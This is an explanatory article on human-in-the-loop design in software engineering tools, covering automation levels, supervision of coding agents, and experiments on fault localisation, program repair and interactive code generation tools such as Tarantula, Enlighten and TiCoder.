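# Human-in-the-loop design in software engineering tools and what it implies for automated code generation

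## What it means to put a human in the loop

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that it cannot finish its task, or take certain steps in it, without a person's input or approval. In software engineering, the system may be a tool that finds faults, repairs programs or generates code, and the person is usually a developer who judges its results, answers its questions or allows it to continue. Researchers developed many of these arrangements for tools that produced one result and then stopped. Developers now also give tasks to coding agents, which run on language models and may take dozens or hundreds of steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. The phrase "human in the loop" has carried over to agents almost unchanged, although overseeing two hundred steps is very different work from reviewing one result.

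### From single answers to long runs

A conventional AI tool for programmers takes one input and returns one output. Treude and Gerosa's *How Developers Interact with AI* sorts such exchanges into eleven types, in all of which something triggers the tool, the tool responds, and the developer reacts. For instance, when a programmer types the first line of a function, the completion tool GitHub Copilot suggests a body, which she accepts or dismisses. Chat assistants follow the same pattern with longer answers.

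*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop between a model, which proposes actions, and a "harness", which executes them and returns what it observed. The model is a language model, so by itself it can only produce text. At the start it receives the task, some standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It then writes a request, such as to search the project for every file that mentions invoices. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its next request. Each step, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command, is an action. A run is the whole sequence of actions, ending when the model submits its work or something stops it. Since every action passes through the harness, a designer can put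 a person in the loop by having the harness hold a request until somebody allows it.

In an invented example, a developer gives an agent the ticket "customers receive duplicate invoices by email", and the agent takes 60 actions. In the first 20, it reads code and logs and concludes that when the mail server is slow to reply, the invoicing program sends the email again because nothing records that the first one went out. Most of the remaining actions edit code and run tests. Three are irreversible, meaning that they are hard to undo. Action 38 is a database migration, which changes the structure of the company's live invoice table. Action 44 deletes stored records that look like duplicates. Action 60 pushes the new code to a shared branch, the copy of the project that the rest of the team works from.

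If an agent's diagnosis at action 20 is wrong, most of its next forty actions are wrong too, though each may look sensible in isolation. A bad suggestion from a completion tool does no such damage unless the developer accepts it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes this as a change from response-oriented to action-oriented systems.

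### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the person's position also appear in aerospace, where Hobbs and Li (2023) define them for aircraft and spacecraft in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person receives updates on its state and guides it. With a human out of the loop, it acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. Their definition of "in the loop" also requires that actions come slowly enough for the person to know what state the system is in and to evaluate each recommendation. Hobbs and Li therefore think the arrangement suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and prefer a human on the loop where people may be too slow.

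Software tools often require approval for only some steps, and the wider sense of human-in-the-loop allows for that. The developer with the invoice ticket is in the loop whether the harness needs her approval before all 60 actions or only before the migration, the deletion and the push. She is on the loop if she watches the agent work and can stop it, and out of the loop if she leaves it to run unattended. A single run can mix these. For example, the agent might read files unsupervised, then wait for her permission to migrate the database.

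### Levels and stages of automation

A finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying undersea vehicles whose mechanical arms an operator controlled from a distance. Nobody could then build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so they set out intermediate degrees of automation. Most readers know the scale in a condensed form, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce and criticise. In paraphrase it runs:

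| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
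| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of 29,585 pull requests (code changes submitted for review before they join the shared project), puts predictive assistants at levels 2 and 3. It puts agents at level 5 when they wait for approval and at level 6 or above when they do not.

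The condensed list omits a restriction that matters for agents. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan himself later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A run of 60 actions contains many such steps, so it has no single level. The developer may approve action 38 at level 5 after the first 37 have run at level 8. If someone treats the whole run as one step and asks her only to approve the finished code, the run appears to be at level 5, even though the migration and the deletion took place before she saw anything. Johnson and colleagues likewise note that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

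They also doubt that a higher number on the scale always means more power for the machine. A computer that only collects options ranks low. But if it filters the options, and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it has already made much of the choice.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this difficulty by separating four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose the harness asks the developer's permission only before commands that change the database. The agent then chooses which files and logs to read and reports on them only if she asks, which is level 8 for gathering information. It works out the cause of the duplicates alone and tells her, which is level 7 for analysis. It suggests one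 remedy, the migration, at level 4, and runs it when she agrees, at level 5. Calling this "a level 5 tool" describes only the last stage, and a wrong diagnosis would have arisen earlier, during analysis. The levels also depend on the tool's settings. Several authors have since proposed autonomy levels specifically for AI systems, some modelled on those for self-driving cars, as in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025). *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that such levels describe how people use an agent, not the product itself.

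### A disputed label

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really AI-in-the-loop systems, in which a person runs the process and the AI assists. They distinguish the two by who has the authority to decide. A video recommender is human-in-the-loop because it takes corrections from people but chooses by itself what to show. In their AI-in-the-loop example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and an AI system warns her that the patient has diabetes. She may decide that relieving acute pain comes first, or she may change the prescription, and she could treat the patient without the AI. Measures such as accuracy are largely enough to evaluate the recommender, but evaluating the physician's system also requires measuring its effect on her decisions and the patient's health.

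The terminology was already unsettled in 2022. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, a paper on content moderation from that year, notes that "human-in-the-loop" often refers to training, where people's feedback improves a model, while "machine-in-the-loop" describes a person who takes advice from an AI system and makes the final decision.

A code-completion tool is AI in the loop by the test of authority. Agents shift that authority. Cheng and Cheng argue that once a system can execute actions, it makes most routine decisions and people step in only when risk, uncertainty or a policy requires it. In the invoice run, the agent might choose 57 actions itself and refer three to the developer. The label "human in the loop", which Natarajan and colleagues find misleading for many older systems, therefore fits agents rather well, but it describes a weaker role for the human than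 most people probably imagine. Natarajan and colleagues also expect both kinds of system to occur within one field. They think software engineering as a whole needs active human decisions, while machines can take over well-defined parts of it, such as detecting vulnerabilities. The invoice ticket combines a well-defined problem, stopping the second email, with a less well-defined one, deciding which stored records the company can do without.

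*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a harsher complaint. The title, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to using "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe when nobody has shown that the person changes anything. The paper draws on Green's 2022 analysis of government algorithms, which argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed systems and escape blame for the harm. The paper also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. For coding agents, this result could count for or against human involvement, since writing code is creation and allowing or refusing an action is a decision.

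Wilson and colleagues distinguish an information loop, in which a person is told what is happening, from a control loop, in which the person's response goes back to the machine and changes what it does. They argue that the metaphor is misleading because decision systems mostly lack this return path. That part of their case does not transfer to coding agents, which have one. An agent's commands change the project, the results go back to the model, and a refusal at the harness changes what happens next, much as an operator's command changes what an undersea arm does. Their other objection still applies, because a developer who is notified of each of the 60 actions but cannot stop them is only in the information loop, however the product is described.

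### What a person needs in order to have influence

Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who takes part, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Together with the conditions in Hobbs and Li, these questions suggest that a person needs information, time, competence and the power to change the outcome. A developer reviewing action 44, the deletion of records, needs all four. If a permission prompt (a request to allow or refuse one action) shows only the delete command, she can't tell which records will be deleted or why the agent classified them as duplicates. If a dozen other prompts are waiting, she may not have time to find out. Two records with the same customer and amount might be duplicates, or an original invoice and its corrected version, and someone in the accounts department may be able to tell when she cannot. Her refusal must also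 arrive before the deletion and prevent it.

Power without information is of little use, as a case reported by Ferris and Bonilla illustrates. A woman without formal training in software engineering ran a platform for a healthcare practice that coding agents had built for her. No change reached the live system without her explicit approval. She could try out a page on a private test copy and judge whether it worked. She could not see for herself whether a backup was usable, so she relied on automatic checks, several of which confirmed only that intermediate events had happened, not that a usable backup existed. The pass rate in another report was based only on checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed the case from two interviews and six months of project records. Because it covers one operator and one platform, it cannot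 show how common such gaps are.

### The jobs a person can have

In Sheridan's account of supervisory control, one supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns over the course of a whole task. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies this account to developers who supervise coding agents. A tool may give a person only some of these five stages, and each stage requires different work from the person.

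Some of the developer's involvement comes before the agent changes anything. As an author of rules, she writes, before knowing what a particular ticket will involve, that the agent may read any file but must never delete records from the live database. As an approver of plans, she reads what the agent intends to do for the current ticket (stop the second email, add a column to the invoice table, remove the duplicates) and approves the plan or sends it back.

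While the agent works, she can be a source of answers, for example when it asks whether a customer with two billing contacts should get one email or two, a question no file in the project settles. As an approver of actions, she allows or refuses individual steps, such as the migration, when the agent reaches them. As a monitor, she approves nothing and steps in only if something looks wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had left people in this kind of job with very high responsibility and very little to do.

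The remaining jobs concern results. A judge, who may never look at the code, decides whether the program behaves correctly, for example by opening a test mailbox and counting the invoices. Software engineers call whatever decides this an oracle, whether it is a person, a test or a written specification. A reviewer reads the patch, the proposed change to the code, before it becomes part of the shared project, and may never see the program's output.

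One person can hold several of these jobs at once. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case approved plans, judged pages on the test copy, and decided which lessons entered the agents' rulebook. She left most of the technical review to other agents.

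## Developers as judges of a tool's finished output

In the oldest arrangement between developers and these tools, the tool works alone until it produces a result, such as a list of suspect lines, a warning or a patch, and the developer then decides whether the result is correct. Most research on this arrangement assumed that competent developers recognise a correct result when they see one, and a few experiments tested this assumption. The tools in these experiments predate coding agents, and each result was small enough to judge in one sitting.

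### Ranking suspicious lines

Fault localisation is the search for the part of a program that causes a failure. Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, introduced a well-known automatic method in 2002, later called Tarantula. It runs the program's tests, records which lines each test executes, and colours the lines according to how far they take part in failures. Later tools turned the same information into a ranked list, using this score for each line:

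suspiciousness = (share of failing tests that run the line) / (share of passing tests that run it + share of failing tests that run it)

Suppose the invoicing program has ten tests. Two of them imitate a slow mail server and fail because the customer receives two emails. The other eight pass. The line that resends an email runs in both failing tests and in two passing ones, where the first email really was lost. Its score is 1 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.8. A line that looks up the customer's address runs in all ten tests and scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. A line that runs only in failing tests scores 1, even if it runs in just one of the two.

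The resend line therefore ranks near the top of the developer's list. It is a good clue, although the line itself is correct. The fault is that the program never records that the first email went out, and the method cannot score a missing line. To find the fault from this clue, the developer has to work out why resending is right in two tests and wrong in two others.

Researchers usually evaluated fault-localization methods without any developers. They took programs with known faults and measured how far down the list the faulty line appeared. *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) compared Tarantula with its rivals this way. A high position is valuable only if the developer reads the list from the top and recognises the fault when she reaches it.

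### Parnin and Orso's experiment

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested both conditions. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students at Georgia Tech had 30 minutes to repair each of two Java programs. In a 2,403-line version of Tetris, a square block moved upwards when the player tried to rotate it. NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML, stopped with an error about a mismatched closing tag. One group had Tarantula's ranked list for Tetris and only ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other group had the reverse. Clicking an entry in the list opened the code at that line.

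On Tetris, students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average, against 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, the averages were 20 minutes 16 seconds with the list and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. For the ten students who finished both tasks, the list cut the average time on Tetris from 14 minutes 28 seconds to 8 minutes 51 seconds, but it brought no measurable gain on NanoXML, the harder program.

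With ten more students, Parnin and Orso changed the faulty line's position in the ranked list. They moved it down from 7th to 35th for Tetris and up from 83rd to 16th for NanoXML, and found that neither change significantly affected how long the students took. Four students with the worse Tetris list made up for the fault's low rank by opening the third-ranked line, which was in the same function.

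The logs help explain why position mattered so little. Students skipped entries in 37% of their moves through the list and reversed direction about ten times each on average. Many said they scanned it for a line that fitted a theory they already had. Only the weakest students, who finished neither task, mostly worked through the list in order.

Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, but only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso concluded that "perfect bug understanding", their name for the idea that seeing the faulty line is enough to understand the bug, is generally unrealistic. Some of the nine might have spotted the fault and used the list to check their idea, but ten minutes was a third of the time allowed. The Tetris fault was a wrong number of orientations for the square block, which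 looks harmless to someone who doesn't know how the rotation code uses that number.

The list did have one advantage that the times do not measure. Several students without it altered the rotation code so that the block stopped rising, which removed the symptom but left the wrong number in place. None of the students who used the list to fix the fault did this.

### Criticisms and later studies

Parnin and Orso listed most of the obvious objections themselves. They had tested two faults, and their participants were students working on unfamiliar code, although some had spent years in industry. The comparison between an easy and a hard task was also flawed, because the NanoXML failure came with a stack trace and the Tetris failure did not. A stack trace records the function calls that led to an error, so it gave students without the list somewhere to start.

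In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?*, a 2012 proposal for a further study, Rößler argued that a bug has no single correct location, because developers can often repair it equally well in several places. He thought a tool should therefore explain the failure and let the developer choose. He had no results to report. For *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues paid eleven professional engineers and one researcher to diagnose and repair 27 real bugs in two widely used C programs. For 18 of the bugs, at least one participant produced a correct repair that differed in concept from the original developers' own. A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements, often in different functions and files, and a list that a developer reads one line at a time is poorly suited to explanations of that kind. Rößler seems to have been right that repairs vary,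 but participants agreed much more about the cause of a failure. On average, ten of the twelve gave essentially the same diagnosis of a bug.

The main evidence against Parnin and Orso comes from Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*. They recruited 36 professionals from two Chinese outsourcing companies and gave each of them four bugs from a set of 16 real ones in four open-source Java projects, the largest of which had 96,000 lines. One group received a list that ranked the faulty line in the top five, another received a list that ranked it sixth to tenth, and the last received no list. The groups averaged 11, 16 and 26 minutes per successful repair, respectively, and repaired 98%, 94% and 77% of the bugs. All the differences in time were significant.

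Xia and colleagues put the faulty lines into the top ten themselves and arranged the other lines at random, instead of running a real fault localisation tool. Their experiment therefore measures the value of a good list, but not how often a tool can produce one. Their results may also explain why Parnin and Orso found no effect of position. Of the 24 professionals with a list, 18 checked the first five entries in order, and only eight continued in order to the sixth. If most people stop around there, moving a line from 83rd to 16th place makes no difference to them.

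The two studies disagree less about whether a list helps developers understand a bug. Xia and colleagues also found that an accurate list did not explain the bug, and that people used it to choose where to pause the program and inspect its values. In one case, the code divided a whole number by two and lost the fraction. All three professionals with the accurate list repaired it, the slowest in about 16 minutes, while the three without a list failed. One of the successful three had not seen the problem from the suspect line alone, but described pausing there and noticing that the result was a whole number when it should not have been.

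An earlier tool, Whyline, supplied more of this context. A user could click on part of a program's display and ask, for instance, why a rectangle was blue, and Whyline would show the statements responsible. Parnin and Orso describe an experiment in which 20 people investigated two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger. With some fault localisation tools, the developer answers questions instead of asking them.

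### From a suspect line to a proposed patch

Automated program repair extends fault localisation by also proposing a fix. A typical repair tool takes the suspect lines, generates many small edits, and runs the tests on each edited version. If a version passes every test, the tool offers it to the developer as a patch. In the invoice example, a repair tool might make the program wait longer for the mail server before it resends. The simulated delay in the tests would then end before the program resent anything, and all ten tests would pass. Customers would still get duplicates whenever the real server took longer than the new wait. Researchers say that such a patch overfits the tests.

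People also write incorrect patches that pass the tests. In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 97% of the 290 patches passed the test that had originally failed, but only 63% survived a careful code review. More than half of the incorrect ones broke something that had worked before. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct, whether a person or a tool wrote it, and the developer still has to judge the patch herself.

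Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, measured how well people judge a tool's finished output. Their 40 participants were senior undergraduates and graduate students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each participant had about 30 minutes to repair each of four real bugs from open-source Java projects. One bug came with no suggestion, and the other three each came with one patch, in random order: a correct patch by the project's developers, a correct patch from a repair tool, and a wrong patch from a repair tool. Every patch passed all the project's tests. Participants did not know where a patch came from or whether it was correct, and the researchers warned them that a patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug.

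| Suggestion received | Correct patch | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed a test | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 80 because nine sessions, in which the two kinds of correct patch were identical, count in both.)

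A correct suggestion from a tool raised the share of correct patches from 38% to 98%. The 14,000% increase in success that Eladawy and colleagues report is an increase in the odds of success, estimated with a statistical model, rather than in the share of correct patches. Correct suggestions also saved time. Participants averaged about 25 minutes without a suggestion, 20 with a correct one from a tool and 17 with a correct one from the developers.

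With a wrong suggestion, the share of correct patches fell to 20%. This is an estimated 65% drop in the odds, though the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.081). The evidence is much stronger that wrong suggestions led people to submit wrong patches that passed the tests, which happened in 27 of 40 sessions, compared with 6 of 40 without a suggestion. Many sessions without a suggestion ended with no patch, so the next person could still see the failing test, whereas a wrong suggestion usually led to a patch that made the test pass without fixing the bug.

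Participants rated the wrong suggestions 6.05 out of 10 on average, against 8.75 for the correct ones from tools, and several wrote that they suspected the patch only treated a symptom. Most submitted an overfitting patch anyway. In 30 of the 40 sessions with a wrong suggestion, participants could not explain the bug afterwards, and in 23 of those 30 they had used the suggestion as their patch. Participants who did not understand a bug used correct suggestions about as often, which suggests that they were hardly judging the patch at all. More experienced programmers did no better, though with 40 students the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

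Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is right, and the researchers set that proportion in the experiment. By a rough calculation from the table, the break-even point is between a fifth and a quarter of suggestions being correct, below which developers would produce fewer correct patches with the tool than without it. The real threshold is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out differences between bugs and the extra harm from a wrong patch that reaches customers.

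Eladawy and colleagues also summarise a 2014 experiment with 95 students, engineers and online workers, who used patches from much older repair tools. Of their submissions, 71% were correct with a good patch, 48% with only the location of the bug, and 33% with a poor patch. People did worse with a poor patch than with the location alone, even though a patch also includes the location. One possible reason is that developers can simply accept or reject a finished patch, but have to find the cause themselves when they are given only a location.

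### How repair researchers treated the developer

Experiments of this kind are rare. Winter, Nowack and colleagues examined 260 works on program repair in *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* and found that only 17 had human participants. Among the papers that presented a new tool without human participants, about two thirds cited a problem developers face as motivation, and about a third claimed that the tool would help developers. Only about a fifth mentioned any new task for the developer, such as checking patches or writing a specification. Winter and colleagues conclude that keeping people out of the loop appeared to be a central aim of the field.

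The quality of the 17 human studies was also uneven. They scored an average of 8.3 on an 18-point checklist covering matters such as recruitment and analysis. One study had a single participant, who thought the tool could supply fixes in 43% of cases, and its paper concluded that the tool reduced human effort in code review to a significant extent. In 11 of the studies, most participants were students or online workers.

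Two studies found that tools or their patches helped people complete a task successfully, and two found that they did not. In one of the studies that found no benefit, by Cambronero and colleagues, some of the 12 participants could choose from five patches, all of which passed the tests but only one of which was correct. These participants were no faster or more accurate than the others, and spent most of their time trying to understand the defect and how the patches related to it. In another experiment, people with a repair tool introduced more faults than people without one, and the researchers suspected that they had relied on it too much. The studies used different tools, tasks and comparisons, so one cannot average their results.

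### Two industrial designs

Companies that use such tools daily have to judge whether an output was correct by what their developers do with it, because they cannot ask a researcher.

Google applied this idea to static analysis, which looks for likely mistakes in code without running it. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues (2018) describe a platform that shows warnings during code review. They call a warning an "effective false positive" if a developer sees it and takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not mistaken warnings that lead them to tidy the code. Each analyser must keep its effective false positives below 10%. Developers can mark a warning as not useful, and if too many do, the platform's team can switch off the analyser until its authors improve it.

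This rule protects developers' attention, which the earlier experiments suggest is easy to lose. Several of Parnin and Orso's students gave up on the ranked list for NanoXML after too many irrelevant lines, and one of the professionals in Xia and colleagues' study abandoned the list when the first few entries turned out to be harmless. The rule cannot detect a bad suggestion that people accept, so most of the 27 participants who submitted overfitting patches after seeing a wrong suggestion would count as satisfied users by Google's measure.

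Facebook's SapFix proposes patches, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one. According to Eladawy and colleagues, engineers judged 48% of its patches correct but edited half of those by hand, so they used only about a quarter of all the patches unchanged. Winter and colleagues report that engineers accepted 42% of the suggestions from Getafix, the company's other repair tool. Rates this low may be acceptable, because an engineer who rejects a patch loses only the time spent reading it. The rates depend on the engineers' judgement, so the 48% may include patches that only looked right. Eladawy and colleagues add that SapFix and Getafix might speed up repairs just by drawing attention to particular bugs.

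### What the arrangement assumes

All of these designs depend on the result being small. Eladawy and colleagues excluded bugs that required changes in more than one place in the code, and they cite a finding that only 7.7% of human-written patches for industrial bugs were localised enough for most repair tools to attempt. The invoice agent has no such limit. By the end it has changed the program, the invoice table and the stored records, all based on one early diagnosis. Participants often could not explain a bug after half an hour with a change in one place, so the developer is unlikely to reconstruct that diagnosis from a much larger change, especially when the tests pass.

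They also assume that the judge knows the code. Participants in the experiments were mostly new to the programs, while Facebook's engineers presumably knew theirs better. The developer with the invoice ticket may know the invoicing program well, so the assumption may partly hold for her. But she has not read the logs from which the agent drew its conclusion, and she cannot determine from knowledge of the code alone which stored records are true duplicates.

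The assumption that a developer loses little by rejecting a tool's output fails completely when an agent acts before she reviews its work. The assumption holds for Tarantula, whose list changes nothing in the program, and for SapFix, whose patch has no effect on the product until an engineer accepts it. If the developer first judges the agent's work when it is ready to push the code, she can still keep a bad patch off the shared branch, but any migration or deletion the agent ran has already happened.

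## Developers as a source of answers the tool lacks

Some tools question the developer before they have a result to show. They generate and run programs on their own, and ask when they need information they cannot compute, usually whether some behaviour is correct or which of several results is better. Each question covers much less than a review of a finished patch, and the answer changes what the tool does next. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, algorithmic debugging, which Shapiro proposed in the early 1980s. The debugger goes through the function calls in a failing run and asks whether each one was correct, ruling out parts of the program until it has isolated the fault.

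Asking developers for answers the tool lacks works only if they know those answers. Several of the experiments could not test whether developers know them, because a program answered in their place.

### LEARN2FIX: asking whether the bug is there

Most repair tools need a set of tests, but a user who reports a bug may have only the one input that triggered it. In *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019), Böhme, Geethal and Pham introduced LEARN2FIX for this situation. They reasoned that a user who cannot read the code can still tell expected from unexpected behaviour.

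The example program takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides and returns 1 if the triangle is equilateral, 2 if it is isosceles, 3 if no sides are equal and 4 if no such triangle exists. The programmer tested for an equilateral triangle with "a == b == c". When a equals b, the computer gets 1 for "true" and then compares that 1 with c. For sides of 2, 2 and 2, the program therefore returns 2, for isosceles, and a user reports the mistake.

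LEARN2FIX first varies the reported input by making small changes to its numbers, such as adding or subtracting one, and runs the faulty program on each variant. It stays close to the original because similar inputs are likely to trigger the bug too. In the example, three of the ten variants triggered the bug, whereas an input of three lengths drawn at random from a computer's normal range of whole numbers would almost never do so.

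It then shows the user some of the variants with the program's output for each, and asks whether the bug is observed. For sides of 2, 2 and 1, the program wrongly outputs "equilateral", so the user says yes. For 2, 3 and 2, it correctly outputs "isosceles", so she says no.

LEARN2FIX uses these replies to learn an automatic oracle, a logical formula that is true of every case the user has called faulty and false of every case she has called correct. With only the original report, the formula classifies every input as faulty. With enough answers, it should approach an exact description of the bug, which in this example affects all equilateral triangles except the one with sides of 1, and isosceles triangles whose third side is 1. The formula describes only where this program goes wrong, which is a smaller task than learning to classify triangles correctly.

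Most variants do not trigger the bug, and the tool would learn little from a user confirming correct outputs. LEARN2FIX therefore asks about a variant only if the current formula, or at least half of a "committee" of 20 alternative formulas, predicts a fault. It discards the other variants. To get each alternative formula, the tool adds one invented answer to the user's real ones and learns the formula again. When it has used up its questions, it passes the labelled tests to GenProg, an existing repair tool.

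Böhme, Geethal and Pham tried this on 552 faulty programs from programming contests, all of which took numbers and returned numbers. They allowed 10, 20 or 30 questions per program. For the median program, the learned oracle classified between 75% and 84% of a separate set of hand-labelled tests correctly, depending on the number of questions. They also used such tests to check GenProg's patches:

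| Tests given to GenProg | Separate tests the patched program still failed (average) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| LEARN2FIX, 10 questions | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| LEARN2FIX, 20 questions | 10.1% | 0% |
| LEARN2FIX, 30 questions | 10.3% | 0% |

Ten questions brought little improvement, and going from 20 to 30 brought none. The paper's summary puts the effort at fewer than 20 questions, which is about where the benefit appears. GenProg also repaired fewer programs with LEARN2FIX's tests than with the handwritten ones. The researchers attribute this to the size of the test sets, since the median handwritten set had only six tests and a larger set is harder to satisfy. Some of the improvement in quality may therefore come from a difference in which programs GenProg repaired.

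The researchers simulated the answers to these questions instead of asking people. They had a corrected version of every program, and they counted the bug as observed whenever the faulty and corrected versions gave different outputs. The simulated answers were therefore always right. The learning method depends on this because it looks for a formula that fits every answer, so a mistaken "no" becomes part of the oracle. The experiment also assumed that the user would supply the correct output for each labelled test, which GenProg requires. That is easy for a triangle, but for an invoice with a discount and two tax rates, the user might see at once that the total is wrong and still need ten minutes to work out the right one.

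### Enlighten: asking about one step of the program

Orso's experiment with Parnin had found little benefit from ranked lists of suspicious lines. Orso also helped develop Enlighten, the tool presented in *Enlightened Debugging*. Enlighten starts from the same kind of ranking, but the developer doesn't have to read the list. The tool picks a suspicious function call from a failing test, shows the call's inputs and outputs, and prompts the developer to identify which of these values are correct.

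In the researchers' example, a program keeps a pile of items and a count of them. Removing an item from an empty pile should do nothing, but the faulty code lowers the count to −1, and a later step crashes. The ranking wrongly gives first place to the function that empties the pile. Enlighten shows that this function set the count to 0, and the developer marks the value as correct. It then shows the step that crashed, and she marks its input of −1 as wrong. The third question shows her the fault, which is that the removal step received 0 and produced −1.

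When a developer marks a value as correct, Enlighten counts it as a passing test for the lines that produced it, with ten times the weight of an ordinary test. If she marks an input as wrong, Enlighten looks at earlier calls. If she marks an output as wrong, it concentrates on that call and the calls it made.

Li and colleagues first simulated the developer, again using a corrected version of each program. They left out faults that the initial ranking already put at the top. Enlighten found 23 of 27 real faults within ten questions, and over 96% of 1,780 planted faults. They then made the simulated developer accept some wrong values as correct. When 30% of the answers were wrong in this way, Enlighten needed about 43% more questions but still found nearly every fault. They did not test the effect of calling correct values wrong.

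They also ran an experiment with 24 graduate students, each of whom looked for one fault with Enlighten and another with ordinary debugging tools. Everyone found the two easier faults, taking 9.4 minutes on average with Enlighten and 15.5 without it. On the two harder faults, all 12 students using Enlighten succeeded, in 9.5 minutes on average, compared with 7 of 12 using ordinary tools, in 23.2 minutes. One of the harder faults was the NanoXML fault from Parnin and Orso's experiment. All six students who looked for it with Enlighten found it, in about nine minutes on average, while four of the six using ordinary tools did, in about 24 minutes.

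The students needed 67% more questions on average than the simulated developer. Since 71% of them needed exactly the same number, the others must have needed far more. Participants in a pilot study had given up because they did not understand the code, so in the main study the researchers let everyone ask what a piece of code was supposed to do. The result therefore applies to people who can ask a knowledgeable colleague, and who may be passing on that colleague's knowledge when they answer. Afterwards, students most often asked to see where each call came in the whole execution, because they found it hard to judge values without knowing what had led up to them.

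### Choosing among candidate programs

Program synthesis tools build a program from examples or a description of what it should do. Usually several programs fit. An interactive synthesiser finds an input for which they give different outputs, prompts the user for the correct output, and discards the programs that don't produce it.

TiCoder applies this idea to code from language models. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), it generates candidate tests, prioritizes inputs on which the model's code suggestions produce different outputs, and asks the user to answer "Yes", "No" or "Undef" to each test. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the suggestions may handle repeated elements differently. If the user rejects a test that expects repeats in the output, TiCoder removes the suggestions that keep them. The tests the user approves stay with the project, where they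 can catch later mistakes.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) evaluated TiCoder on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming problems. With a limit of ten questions, TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval to reach a test that matched the user's intent. After one answer on MBPP and two on HumanEval, it outperformed CodeT, which uses generated tests to choose code without asking anyone.

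*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a later experiment with 15 professional developers, who used three assistants. One only displayed all the code suggestions. The other two were versions of TiCoder. One showed a test and asked whether its output was right, and the other gave an input and asked for the output. Developers had to judge the tests correctly as well as choose the right code. *Intent Formalization* reports that they evaluated the code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and that most of them preferred it. They also reported significantly less mental effort, even though they had to check the tests as well. The sample was small and the problems were short, so developers could probably keep the whole task in mind while answering.

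### The arithmetic of questions

Suppose a tool has sixteen candidate programs, one of which is right. An ideal yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates in half, so each answer reduces the number from sixteen to eight, then to four, two and one. Four questions are enough. In general, *n* candidates need log₂ *n* ideal questions. If a person answers each one correctly with probability *p*, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that every answer is right is

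*p*^(log₂ *n*)

With *p* at 90% and sixteen candidates, this is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the tool discards the right program about one time in three. Nothing warns the user, because any set of four answers leaves exactly one program.

| Candidates | Ideal questions | All answers right, at 90% each | At 95% each | At 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
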